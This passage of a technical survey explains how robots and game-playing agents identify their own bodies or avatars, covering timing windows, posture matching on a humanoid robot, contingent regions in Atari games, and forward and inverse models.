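To test whether a person could fool the program, they asked a volunteer to shake her hand as soon as she saw Nico move. In 15 of 44 attempts, the program labelled some part of her hand as Nico's. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so when Nico responded early in its window, she had time to move before the window closed. Stoytchev's window has the same weakness. His artificial mimic lagged by 0.66 seconds and fell well outside it, but a mimic that lagged by less than about a quarter of a second would usually have passed. A narrower window would exclude more mimics but would also reject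 more of the robot's own movements.

Gold and Scassellati also hoped to use late responses. Something that moves almost immediately after a command is probably part of the robot. Something that responds later, or keeps moving after the robot stops, may be an object the robot has affected, such as a ball it dropped. An even longer delay suggests a person. They planned to have Nico cry out and study whoever came, as an infant might.

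The window method also has a problem when Nico turns its head. The whole picture moves at the right time, so the program would label the room as "self". Gold and Scassellati suggest telling the robot in advance which motors change its viewpoint, and compare this to how human vision suppresses the motion caused by rapid eye movements. But this gives the robot some of the knowledge about its body that it was supposed to discover.

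A pattern of movement is harder to match by accident than a single start, because each change of direction has to match too. Fitzpatrick and Metta, in *Grounding vision through experimental manipulation*, had a humanoid called Cog wave its arm back and forth, so the motion in that part of the image reversed whenever the arm did. Their program divided the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and looked for the cells where the motion best matched the speed and direction of the wrist. The best match was on Cog's arm, even with an experimenter's hand moving in the background. They remark that the method would work even if an engineer gave Cog a different-looking arm and stood nearby waving the old one. However, a person can easily move in time with a regular wave, because once they have caught the rhythm they no longer have to wait for each reversal and react to it. Reversing at random moments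 would prevent this.

For Fitzpatrick and Metta, finding the arm is the first link in a causal chain. A robot looking at a cube on a table may not be able to tell where the cube ends if its edges line up with the table's and the two are nearly the same colour. But once the robot knows which part of the image is its arm, it can poke the cube and see what moves on contact. It may later see a person's hand push the same cube, and can then relate that person's actions to its own. An error in the first link would carry over to the rest, because a robot that mistook a bystander's hand for its own would also conclude that it had moved whatever the hand pushed.

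### Using every frame

Stoytchev's program and the 2005 version of Nico's use only the moments at which something starts to move. Gold and Scassellati's Bayesian program also uses the frames in which an object keeps moving or stays still. Let $\Phi_t$ record whether the robot's motors are running in frame $t$, and $M_t$ whether the object appears to move. If the object is the robot's arm, the probability of everything the program has seen it do is

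$$\prod_t P(M_t \mid \Phi_t).$$

The program calculates a similar product for an inanimate object and for a person, and compares the three. Given the probabilities it learned, each frame in which the motors run and the object stays still reduces the likelihood of "self" relative to "inanimate" by a factor of about 3.6.

In the remaining case, an object moves while the motors are idle. Counterintuitively, this raises the odds of "self" against "inanimate" by a factor of about 5, because the arm appeared to move in 11% of such frames and inanimate objects in only 2%. The arm's figure is probably that high because its image and the motor signals did not start and stop at quite the same time. The program also considers a third explanation, "person". Once it has inferred that a person is moving, it assigns a 73% probability to seeing movement, so the same frame favours "person" even more strongly.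 Without this third option, the program might have classified a juggler's hands as its own.

Nico learned these probabilities without anyone telling it which object was its arm. Every run started with all of them at 0.5, so the program did not assume at first that the arm moves when the motors run. It updated them with each observation, weighted by how likely the object currently seemed to be the arm. It used the same probabilities to model people. The result is crude, but it only has to be good enough to compete with the other two models. According to Stoytchev, a 2009 version of the program still worked when a person tried to mimic the robot.

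In the *mirror test*, an animal with a mark on its face sees its reflection and passes if it reaches for the mark. Gold and Scassellati argue that matching movements to motor signals may be enough to pass, because Nico's program classified the reflected arm as "self" without any concept of how it appears to others, which some psychologists consider necessary. Nico did only part of the test, however, because it never had to find a mark on its own body. It was also much faster than children, who take nearly two years to recognise themselves in a mirror. Nico needed four minutes of practice without a mirror and then one sweep of its arm in front of one. Gold and Scassellati suggest that children may be learning much more detailed models of their movements, including where each limb should appear, and that what they see in a mirror does not match those expectations.

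### Matching a posture to joint angles

Nico's program reduced the arm to two states, moving or not moving, but a humanoid's joints provide far more information. Chen and colleagues trained a program to pick out the body of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints, in a picture that also contained another body. They did not tell the program which body was the robot's or give it a model of how the limbs connect.

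Suppose the joint sensors show that the left arm is up and the right arm is down. One of the two silhouettes in the current camera frame should have that posture, although the program has not yet learned how a given set of joint angles looks from outside. A minute earlier, the robot was probably in another posture, so neither silhouette in that frame should match. The program can therefore train by picking which of several frames the camera took at the same moment as a joint reading, because it always has the correct answer to check against. To pick well, it has to learn what the robot looks like in each posture.

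The program contains two neural networks. One turns the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a vector $f$. The other turns each silhouette into a vector, giving $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two in a frame. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot products $s_1 = f \cdot g_1$ and $s_2 = f \cdot g_2$ measure how well each silhouette fits the reading. The program then gives each silhouette a weight,

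$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau}},$$

and represents the whole frame by the weighted sum $b = \alpha_1 g_1 + \alpha_2 g_2$. The constant $\tau$ controls how decisively the better match wins. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.003, so that similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 produce weights of 97% and 3%.

Training uses batches of 32 frames with their joint readings. For reading $i$, the loss is

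$$-\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot b_i / 0.01)}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} \exp(f_i \cdot b_j / 0.01)},$$

which is small when the reading fits its own frame much better than the other 31. Early in training, the program often gives most of the weight to the wrong silhouette. But the other body's posture has no stable relation to the joint angles, so those choices teach it nothing consistent, while the correct choices all push the networks in the same direction. After training, the program labels whichever silhouette has the higher similarity as the robot.

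The program could have identified the robot by its location or appearance instead of by matching joint readings to posture. To rule out location, Chen and colleagues left the robot's position out of the joint reading and shifted and rescaled every silhouette to a standard position and size. Their 25,667 real frames showed the robot with a human, so the program could have learned to prefer anything robot-shaped. They therefore trained and tested it separately on 9,000 simulated frames with two identical robots, where only posture distinguished them.

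The table gives the share of test frames in which each method chose the right body. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Robot and human | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' program | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same program, averaging the two silhouettes | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

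The averaging variant weights both silhouettes equally during training, so half of each frame's representation is irrelevant to the joint reading. It is unclear why this hurts so much more when the other body is human. One possible reason is that the second robot's posture in simulation was random, whereas the human and the robot shared a room, so any chance correlation between their movements would have been misleading.

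The last four rows are vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that take images and text. They received the same scene and the joint angles, but had no training on the task. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as at or marginally above chance, which fits most of them but not LLaVA's 77% when the other body was human. LLaVA was probably using appearance, since it fell to 49% when the bodies were identical. GPT-5.5's 43% is harder to explain, because a model that always picked the robot-shaped body would have scored close to 100% in the scene with a human. This suggests that some of the models had trouble with the question itself. A list of 29 angles is also hard to interpret without knowing which way each joint turns, which Chen and colleagues' program could learn from thousands of examples. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison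 is good evidence that general training did not produce the skill in early 2026, but little evidence about whether such models could learn it.

The 99.69% accuracy depends on the settings, which is more worrying. When Chen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, accuracy fell to 69% with $\tau$ at 0.3, which makes the weights nearly equal, and to 90% without rescaling the silhouettes. Vectors of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers gave 75%, 99.7%, 93% and 98.6%, an uneven pattern that may partly reflect luck in individual training runs. The 99.69% equals the validation score of the best setting, so it may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. A robot on its own could not have ranked the settings by accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires the identity labels that the method otherwise avoids. It might use the training loss instead, but someone would have to check that the setting with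 the lowest loss is also the one that finds the right body.

### From picking out the body to modelling it

Chen and colleagues then used the silhouettes that the program labelled "self" to train a second network. This network takes the robot's joint angles, position and orientation and predicts which points in space the body occupies. Earlier systems of this kind assumed that the robot was the only body in view.

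The team tested how much mistakes in the labels matter by replacing some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's and retraining the network. They scored each version by *intersection over union*, the area the predicted and true silhouettes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect prediction scores 1.

| Correct labels | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
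| Intersection over union | 0.107 | 0.522 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.902 |

With the program's own labels, the score was also 0.902. One wrong label in ten does little harm, though a faint image of the other body starts to appear in the predictions. The score collapses when the share of correct labels drops from 60% to 50%, probably because the network is trained to minimise squared error. Its best prediction for a point in the image is therefore the average of the labels there. If 60% of the labels are right, a typical point on the robot's body averages about 0.6, just above the 0.5 cutoff the team used to count a point as occupied. If 50% are right, the average is at the cutoff.

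These mistakes were random, which is probably the easiest kind to tolerate. A real program would be more likely to fail repeatedly in the same postures, such as when the robot crouches and looks like the person beside it. The average for those postures could then favour the wrong body even if 95% of all labels were correct.

The body model was accurate enough to guide reaching. The robot used a version trained only on the left hand to work out how to set its arm joints to reach a small lamp on a table, and it got the centre of its hand within 10 centimetres of the lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach the lamp through a hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 settings.

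### Supplied outlines, a fixed camera and an independent partner

Chen and colleagues used SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, to divide each image into bodies before their program receives it. They report that its errors did not affect their results, but acknowledge that a failure at this stage would carry through to the rest. The outlines also provide knowledge in advance, such as that an arm and the leg below it belong to the same body, which Stoytchev's robot had to work out marker by marker. If the robot shook hands with someone or carried a large box, a single outline might include the other person or the box along with the robot.

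Each frame also contained exactly two candidates, one of which was always the robot. The program cannot output "neither", so it would still choose a body if the robot left the frame. More bodies would also create more chances for a false match. If each distractor independently matched better than the robot's body in 0.5% of frames, ten distractors would lower accuracy to about 95%. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested crowded scenes.

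The camera stood still, 1.93 metres in front of the robot, because the program learns how joint angles look from one particular place. The same posture has a different silhouette from the side, and a moving camera would break the match unless the program also knew where the camera was. Using the robot's own eyes would be harder still, because they would show its hands and forearms from above and almost never its whole body, and the view would change with every turn of the neck. Bahrick and Watson took care over viewpoint in their work with infants. They placed their camera between the two screens, facing the infant from about head height, and turned it upside down so that the legs on the screen extended upwards, as they do when one looks down at them. Chen and colleagues' robot saw itself from outside, more as a person sees herself on a security monitor.

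The method also needs the other body to move independently. In the simulated scenes it did, because the team paired robot images at random. A perfect synchronous copy would defeat this method, as it would any other that relies on watching. Posture matching is also weaker than timing when the copy lags slightly. A robot that moves slowly will be in nearly the same posture two-thirds of a second later, so a single frame may not distinguish it from a copy with that lag, which Stoytchev's program could reject easily. Unlike timing, posture matching works when the robot is standing still. The two could be combined by comparing a short sequence of joint readings with a short sequence of frames.

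A partner's movements may depend on the robot's even when the partner isn't copying it. Chen and colleagues have in mind robots that work alongside people. If a person holds out a cup each time the robot extends its arm, her posture carries information about the robot's joint angles, and training will reward the program for using it. The robot's own silhouette should normally carry more information, but it would be safer to train on random movements, which nobody can anticipate and which have no purpose for a person to respond to.

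Joint sensors also measure where a limb is regardless of what moved it. If someone switched off the motors and lifted the robot's arm, the silhouette would still match the reading, and the program would still classify the arm as "self". Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, distinguish a sense of *ownership*, the feeling that a body is one's own, from a sense of *agency*, the feeling of causing one's movements. Posture matching addresses ownership, while Stoytchev's method is closer to agency because it starts from commands. An arm that someone else lifted at an arbitrary time would usually fail his test. For a robot in ordinary use, the two methods give the same result. A program that plays Freeway receives no joint readings from the chicken, so it has to find its avatar from its own actions and the images that follow.

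## Predicting what would have happened under another action

An agent can predict the effects of other actions with a *forward model*, which takes the current picture and an action and predicts the next picture. The agent runs the model once for each available action and compares the predictions. Any parts of the picture that differ between predictions depend on the action.

Here is a tiny version of Freeway, with C for the chicken and K for a car:

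```
now          after "up"   after no-op
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . K .    . C . . K    . . . . K
. C . . .    . . . . .    . C . . .
```

The picture predicted for "up" differs from the current one in four cells, because the car and the chicken each leave one cell and enter another. It differs from the picture predicted for doing nothing in only two cells, the chicken's old one and its new one, because the car ends up in the same place either way. The comparison works even if the agent then does nothing and only the car moves.

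### Contingent regions in Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues brought this comparison to Atari games. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let $o^a_{x,y}(h)$ be the colour of pixel $(x,y)$ in the next picture if the agent now takes action $a$. The contingent region is

$$C(h) = \{(x,y) : \exists\, a, a' \text{ such that } o^a_{x,y}(h) \neq o^{a'}_{x,y}(h)\}.$$

The emulator they used was deterministic and could save and reload a game, so they could compute this set exactly. Their program saved the game, tried one of the 18 joystick actions, recorded the picture, reloaded, and tried the next.

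They used these results as labels to train a predictor for each game, so that an agent could find the region during play without reloading. To collect varied but realistic situations, they had a person play each of 51 games for at least two minutes. The program followed the recording for some number of steps and then took 300 random actions. The team divided the screen into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels and counted a block as contingent if any of its pixels was, which reduced the predictions per frame from 33,600 to 1,344. The predictor was a logistic regression on the colours around each location in the current and previous frames.

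The predictor's average accuracy was 96.9%, but one that never marked any pixel as contingent would also score well, because most of the screen is not contingent. Only 40% of the pixels it marked were contingent, and it found 57% of all contingent pixels. Bellemare and colleagues attribute these low figures to the blocks, which can't follow the edges of a sprite. They report that the predictor correctly found the region around the avatar in every game that had an avatar.

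They also built a version that needs no reloading. It learns from ordinary play how likely each pixel is to change colour after each action. If the probability is $p$ after one action and $q$ after another, their measure of the difference (a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

$$D = (p-q)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

A pixel counted as contingent if $D$ reached 4 for some pair of actions. With natural logarithms, 90% against 10% gives 3.5 and fails, while 95% against 5% gives 5.3 and passes. No threshold suited every game. The best threshold for Space Invaders was 0.1, which 50% against 34% is enough to reach, while Beam Rider needed a threshold of 10, which even 99% against 1% does not reach. With the threshold at 4, only 22% of the pixels the predictor marked were contingent, and it found 36% of the contingent pixels. Predicting only *whether* a pixel changes also misses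 pixels that change after both actions but to different colours.

The team then gave the avatar's location to a linear learner, which estimates the value of a situation by adding up weighted features. Their basic features recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each of 224 tiles. With these, a car in a given tile adds the same amount to the estimate wherever the chicken is, so the learner can't represent that a car is dangerous only when the chicken is in front of it. The team therefore tracked the avatar, divided the screen into 100 cells, and made a separate copy of every feature for each cell the avatar might be in. One of the resulting 2.9 million features might be "yellow in this tile while the avatar is in that cell".

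They tested this on 46 games not used during design. The new features significantly raised the score in 17 games and lowered it in 7. With a second feature set, based on the two most common colours in each tile of a finer grid, they raised it in 22 and lowered it in 6. When the regions came from ordinary play instead of reloading, the second set still helped, though less, and the first no longer did. They did not track another object for comparison, so some of the gain might come simply from having a hundred times as many features.

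The tracker's assumption that the effects of actions cluster around the avatar did not always hold. In Asterix, the icons showing the remaining lives also responded to the agent and caused tracking errors. In the 15 side-scrolling and first-person games, much of the screen responds to every action. The location features rarely helped in these games, although the extended version of the basic set did significantly worse in only one.

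### What reloading makes possible

By acting randomly in ordinary play, an agent can learn the distribution of outcomes that follows each action. But *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even with unlimited experience of this kind, the agent cannot determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had taken a different action.

The proof uses a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. After action $a$, the outcome is $U$. In one world, $a'$ also gives $U$, and in another it gives $1-U$. Every outcome is equally likely after either action in both worlds, so the agent cannot distinguish the worlds from ordinary data. Yet if the agent took $a$ and got 0.9, then $a'$ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. If a simulator restores its random numbers along with the rest of the game, the agent can try $a'$ and see which result it gives. If the simulator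 restores everything except the random numbers, the agent only gets more samples of each distribution.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless for finding an avatar. An agent that can't foresee $U$ can't use $a'$ to steer the outcome in either world. If control means a difference between distributions, the agent doesn't control the outcome in either world. Comparing reloaded games can overstate what the agent controls. Suppose a game draws a random number whenever the player fires. Firing then shifts all later draws, so different fish swim onto the screen. The comparison would mark the fish as contingent even though no player could choose which fish appeared.

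Sharing random numbers between branches also greatly reduces the number of repetitions needed to compare two actions. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) writes the outcome of action $a$ as $C + E_a$, where $C$ is everything the action does not affect. The difference between two actions has variance $\text{Var}(E_a - E_b)$ if both branches share the same $C$, and $2\,\text{Var}(C)$ more if each branch has its own, independent $C$. If the traffic has a variance of 100 and the difference between the effects of the chicken's two actions has a variance of 1, an agent without shared random numbers would need about 200 times as many repetitions for the same precision.

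### What changed and what the agent caused

If an agent controls whatever it could affect, a box it could have pushed counts as controlled even when the agent stands still. Corcoll and colleagues object that an agent rewarded for control in this sense would earn a reward for almost anything it did. They ask instead what the chosen action caused. To answer that, they draw on research about blame. If lightning starts a forest fire, people blame the lightning rather than the oxygen, because oxygen is normally there.

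Their *perceived effect* is everything that changed between two pictures, $e_p^a = o' - o$. To get the *controlled effect*, they subtract what would normally have changed, which they define as the average over all the actions $\tilde a$ that the agent could have taken:

$$e_c^a = e_p^a - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[e_p^{\tilde a}\big].$$

Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward it should bring than the policy's average.

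Without a simulator, the agent has to estimate both terms. Corcoll and colleagues' *Controlled Effect Network* has two branches. The normal branch receives only the picture and outputs $\hat e_n$. The controlled branch also receives the action and outputs $\hat e_c$. Training minimises

$$\big\|\hat e_c + \hat e_n - e_p\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|\hat e_n - e_p\big\|^2.$$

The controlled branch can make the first term as small as possible whatever the normal branch outputs. The second term therefore determines $\hat e_n$, which becomes the average change in that situation because the average minimizes squared error. The controlled branch then predicts the difference the action makes. In principle any positive $\alpha$ gives this solution, but large values made the masks worse, and the team used 0.01.

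They trained the network on 500,000 random steps in each game and marked the pixels where the predicted controlled effect was not close to zero. To test these masks, they hid every change outside the mask and trained a classifier to infer from the remaining changes how each thing in the game had changed. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A good mask leads to high scores for things the agent controls and low scores for everything else. They compared their method with the attentive dynamics model of Choi and colleagues, which predicts the action from two frames.

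| Game | Thing | Controlled? | Controlled Effect Network | Attentive dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | agent | yes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Spiders | spider | no | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters | agent | yes | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Clusters | boxes | yes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights | agent | yes | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Lights | distant lights | yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | character | yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
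| Montezuma's Revenge | skull | no | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The network's scores in Clusters varied by about 0.4, which suggests that some runs failed outright. The comparison also disadvantages the attentive dynamics model, which marks coarse patches and was not designed to outline boxes or lights. A model that only has to infer the action can ignore a box once it has detected where the agent went.

Corcoll and colleagues also rewarded agents for reaching new controlled effects. In Clusters, where the agent has to push coloured boxes onto matching blocks, an agent with this reward quickly learned to move the boxes into place. An agent given the same kind of reward, but based on a model that predicts actions, learned to place only one box.

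### Choosing the baseline

The average is an awkward definition of "normal". If one of five actions pushes the box, the normal outcome includes a fifth of a push, so an agent that stands still is credited with *minus* a fifth of a push. The box then counts as controlled again, which the definition was supposed to prevent. When Corcoll and colleagues computed the correct answers for Montezuma's Revenge by reloading the game, they used the most common outcome instead of the average. By that definition, an agent that stands still has no effect on the box.

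They also considered a no-op baseline but rejected it because doing nothing can have consequences, such as when a bomb is about to explode. Suppose the agent loses one unit of health if it stays put or goes left, and none if it goes right, up or down. The table shows how much of the change in health counts as the agent's effect under each baseline.

| Baseline | Normal change | Agent stays | Agent goes right |
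|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average over the five actions | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Most common outcome | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Policy that goes right 90% of the time, otherwise stays | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Policy that stays 90% of the time, otherwise goes right | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

The no-op baseline assigns no blame for standing still. The average depends on the list of actions, so adding ten buttons that do nothing would cut the blame for staying from 0.6 to 0.2. With the policy as the baseline, habitual actions count as normal, so an agent that reliably walks away from bombs gets almost no credit for surviving them. The Controlled Effect Network has this problem too, because its normal branch learns the average over the actions the agent took during training. Corcoll and colleagues therefore recommend training it on random actions, although in their exploration experiments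 they used the learning agent's actions.

The choice of baseline hardly matters for finding an avatar. In every row, the figure for staying is 1 lower than the figure for going right, because a baseline subtracts the same amount from every action. Chen, Wang and Li prove this for any weighted average over the actions. An agent that compares all its actions will therefore find that it affects its health, whichever of these baselines it uses. The baseline matters when the agent has to determine whether one particular action was responsible. A harmless no-op is the simplest choice where one exists. Action-Controllable Factorization, a method for learning separately controllable features, also uses a no-op.

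### Accurate models that ignore the action

A forward model can predict well overall and still mispredict the avatar. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) trained networks to predict the next frames of five games, including one network that did not receive the action. This network failed to predict the controlled object, yet in every game except Seaquest its squared error was not much higher than that of the others. A sprite of 40 pixels covers about 0.1% of an Atari picture, so leaving it out adds little to the error. Even the networks that received the action had trouble predicting small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders.

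When a network does use the action, its internals can show what the agent controls. In Oh and colleagues' network for Seaquest, a game where the player steers a submarine, about 40% of the internal factors that carried the action varied strongly from one action to another. Using only those factors, the network predicted the submarine's movement and left the rest of the picture blank. When it used only the other factors, it predicted the movement of the other objects but left the submarine in place.

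Newer models can also neglect the action. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, observe that a model can predict what actually happened with low error and still be poor at telling candidate actions apart. They add a training term that requires the action to be recoverable from the prediction. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) tests two driving models by varying only the steering and measuring how far the predicted scene shifts sideways. The shift followed the steering in a diffusion model, which generates pictures from random noise (rank correlation 0.81), but not in a model that predicted the scene directly (−0.18).

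Chen, Wang and Li measured this neglect in four simulated physics tasks, after mixing 64 numbers that changed on their own into the agent's observations. They scaled the errors so that a model predicting no difference between actions would score 1. A model that predicted the whole future scored 1.22 on balancing a pole and 1.04 on reaching with an arm, so its estimates of the action's effect were less accurate than assuming no effect. A model of the same design, trained only on the differences between actions, scored 0.000007 and 0.04 on those tasks. On a simulated walker, it also scored above 1. This second model had a large advantage because it learned from simulated branches that shared random numbers, which a physical robot can't produce.

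### Randomness and delay

Knowing the action improves predictions of the agent but not of the randomly turning spider, so this improvement is a better test of control than the errors of an action-free model. An action-free model fails to predict either one, so treating whatever it fails to predict as controlled would include the spider.

Comparing actions takes more care with models that generate one possible future at a time, because two runs can differ by chance. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under randomly placed obstacles. When they used the model to predict what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, the obstacles changed too. An agent that compared the two pictures would wrongly conclude that it controlled the obstacles. Kim and colleagues fixed this by working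 out which random noise would have made the model produce the actual frame, then running the model again with the same noise and a different action. This reduced the average pixel error in the obstacles from 9.57 to 2.34.

*Counterfactual World Models* has a simpler correction. If the agent took $a$ and observed $z'$, and the model's average predictions are $\mu(a)$ and $\mu(a')$, the estimate for $a'$ is

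$$z' + \mu(a') - \mu(a).$$

For a boat in a hidden current, the observed position already includes the drift, so the model only has to supply the effect of changing the heading. In four simulators, the correction raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The correction fails when chance determines how strongly an action works, as in the current version of Freeway. If the agent presses "up" from a standstill and the console repeats the previous no-op, the chicken stays put, but the model's average prediction for "up" was a rise of 0.75 rows. For the no-op, the correction then gives $0 + 0 - 0.75$, which puts the chicken 0.75 rows below where it started, although a no-op would also have left it in place.

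Delays make prediction harder even without randomness. In Freeway, the player's actions have no effect for nine steps when the chicken starts again from the bottom. One of Oh and colleagues' networks received only the last four frames, which didn't show how much of the pause was left, and its predictions failed during the pause. Comparing actions only one step ahead also misses latent control, such as control over a distant light. Chen, Wang and Li looked 12 steps ahead, varying only the first action and using the same random later actions in every branch. With 18 joystick actions, that would take 216 simulated steps from each starting point, whereas trying every sequence would take more than a thousand trillion branches.

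### From a difference to an avatar

Even a perfect comparison finds everything that responds to the action, so the agent still has to pick out its avatar. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts chase the player, so their movements also depend on the player's. Zhong, Schwing and Peng (2020), in *Disentangling Controllable Object through Video Prediction Improves Visual Reinforcement Learning*, added assumptions to deal with this. Their network also has one branch with the action and one without, plus a mask that assigns each pixel to one of them. They penalised large masks, required the masks to reveal which action the agent took, and favoured masks that moved in the direction of the key. The resulting masks picked out Pac-Man, the submarine in Seaquest and the paddle in Breakout. Giving the masked picture to a game-playing agent raised its average score over 20 games from 223% to 252% of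 the gap between random and human play, though with only two runs per game. The direction rule assumes that the agent knows what its keys mean.

Some of the 2026 models start with the scene already divided up. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a model for robots that works with a list of objects and predicts which of them will affect which others under each candidate action. *SelfWAM* (2026) comes closest to locating the controlled body, because its model predicts a robot's outline in the coming frames from the robot's planned action. The model learned from videos in which the robot's outline was already marked, so it never had to discover which body was the robot's.

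## Predicting the action from the change on the screen

A forward model has to predict the whole next picture, although the action affects only a small part of it. An *inverse model* receives two consecutive pictures and predicts which action the agent took between them. In the tiny Freeway above, the chicken's upward movement shows that the agent pressed "up". The car's movement doesn't help identify the action, because it is the same after either one.

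Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose the state $s$ consists of the chicken's position $c$ and the traffic $k$, which move independently of each other over one step, and only the chicken's movement depends on the action. Then

$$P(a \mid s, s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(c' \mid s, a)\,P(k' \mid s)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(c' \mid s, b)\,P(k' \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(c' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(c' \mid s, b)}.$$

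The term for the traffic's new position cancels, so a good inverse model has to use the chicken's new position. But the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ does not cancel, so if the agent has predictable habits, a model can guess its actions from the first picture without finding the chicken.

The agent knows which key it pressed, so each step of ordinary play provides a labeled example for training an inverse model. Nobody has to mark the avatar's position, and the agent doesn't need a simulator that can reload the game, which Bellemare and colleagues used for their most accurate labels. But an inverse model predicts an action, not the avatar's position. The internal features of such models, which earlier researchers used to reward curiosity, don't show the position either. Locating the avatar requires knowing which part of the picture the prediction came from.

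### From two frames to a location

Choi and colleagues designed their *attentive dynamics model* so that this can be read off directly. It takes two colour frames, each resized to 160 by 160 pixels. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, turns each frame into a 9 by 9 grid with 16 numbers per cell. Each cell summarises a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap by half.

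Let $\phi_t(i,j)$ be the numbers in cell $(i,j)$ at time $t$. For every cell, a small neural network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) computes one score per action from the cell's current features and how they have just changed:

$$e_t(i,j) = \text{MLP}\big(\big[\phi_t(i,j) - \phi_{t-1}(i,j);\ \phi_t(i,j)\big]\big).$$

Another MLP gives each cell a single number, $\tilde\alpha_t(i,j) = \text{MLP}(\phi_t(i,j))$, for how much its scores should count. A function called sparsemax converts the 81 numbers into weights that add up to 1:

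$$\alpha_t = \text{sparsemax}(\tilde\alpha_t).$$

Sparsemax is similar to the more common softmax, but it sets low weights to exactly zero. Given the numbers 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax returns 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax returns 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The weights form the *attention mask*. The model adds up the scores of all the cells, weighted by the mask, and converts the totals into probabilities:

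$$p(\hat a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}, s_t) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i,j} \alpha_t(i,j)\, e_t(i,j)\Big).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the action the agent took.

Suppose the agent pressed "up" in Freeway. The chicken's cell gives "up" a score of 4 and the other two actions 0, and every other cell gives all three actions 0. If the chicken's cell has 10% of the weight, the model assigns "up" a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. If it has 90% of the weight, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Training therefore shifts the weight towards the chicken, even though no label marks the chicken's position.

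The mask depends only on the current frame, so it cannot respond to movement directly. The model has to learn what the avatar looks like. This lets it find an avatar that is standing still, but it may also give weight to anything that looks the same, such as Freeway's second chicken.

### Learning from the agent's own play

Choi and colleagues trained the model on the agent's latest experience while the agent was learning to play. This is convenient, but it produces worse data than random key presses would.

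Some of the recorded actions had no effect, such as keys pressed in mid-jump in Montezuma's Revenge, so the recorded key is effectively a random label. A model trained to predict it may put all its weight on an irrelevant cell. To discourage this, the team added a loss term that favours spread-out masks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\mathcal{H}(\alpha_t)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. If the action can be predicted from one cell, concentrating the weight there lowers the main loss by more than it raises this term. If no cell predicts the action, the mask becomes closer to uniform.

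The data also shifts as the agent improves. When it reaches a new room, the avatar appears against an unfamiliar background and the mask may miss it. The main loss adjusts a cell's scores only in proportion to the cell's weight, so a cell with zero weight learns nothing from it. The team therefore also trained every cell to predict the action by itself, with its own cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cell}}^{i,j}$. The avatar's cell can then learn in the new room even while the mask is elsewhere, and once its scores are good, moving weight to it lowers the main loss. The full loss is

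$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cell}}^{i,j} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

Finally, a learning agent may hardly vary its actions. Early in training, the Freeway agent pressed "up" almost all the time. A model that always predicted "up" was therefore nearly always right, whether its mask was on a car or on the chicken. When the team trained several versions of the model on the same recorded play, the extra terms helped the mask reach the chicken sooner in Freeway but made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. The terms can keep the mask from settling on a car too early, but the model can rule out the car only if the key presses vary more.

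### How close the mask gets

The model's estimate of the avatar's position is the cell with the largest weight. To steady it, Choi and colleagues averaged the masks over time, with

$$\bar\alpha_t = (1-\omega_t)\,\bar\alpha_{t-1} + \omega_t\,\alpha_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is the largest weight in the new mask. A concentrated mask mostly replaces the old average. A diffuse one, such as the model should produce during a jump, barely changes it.

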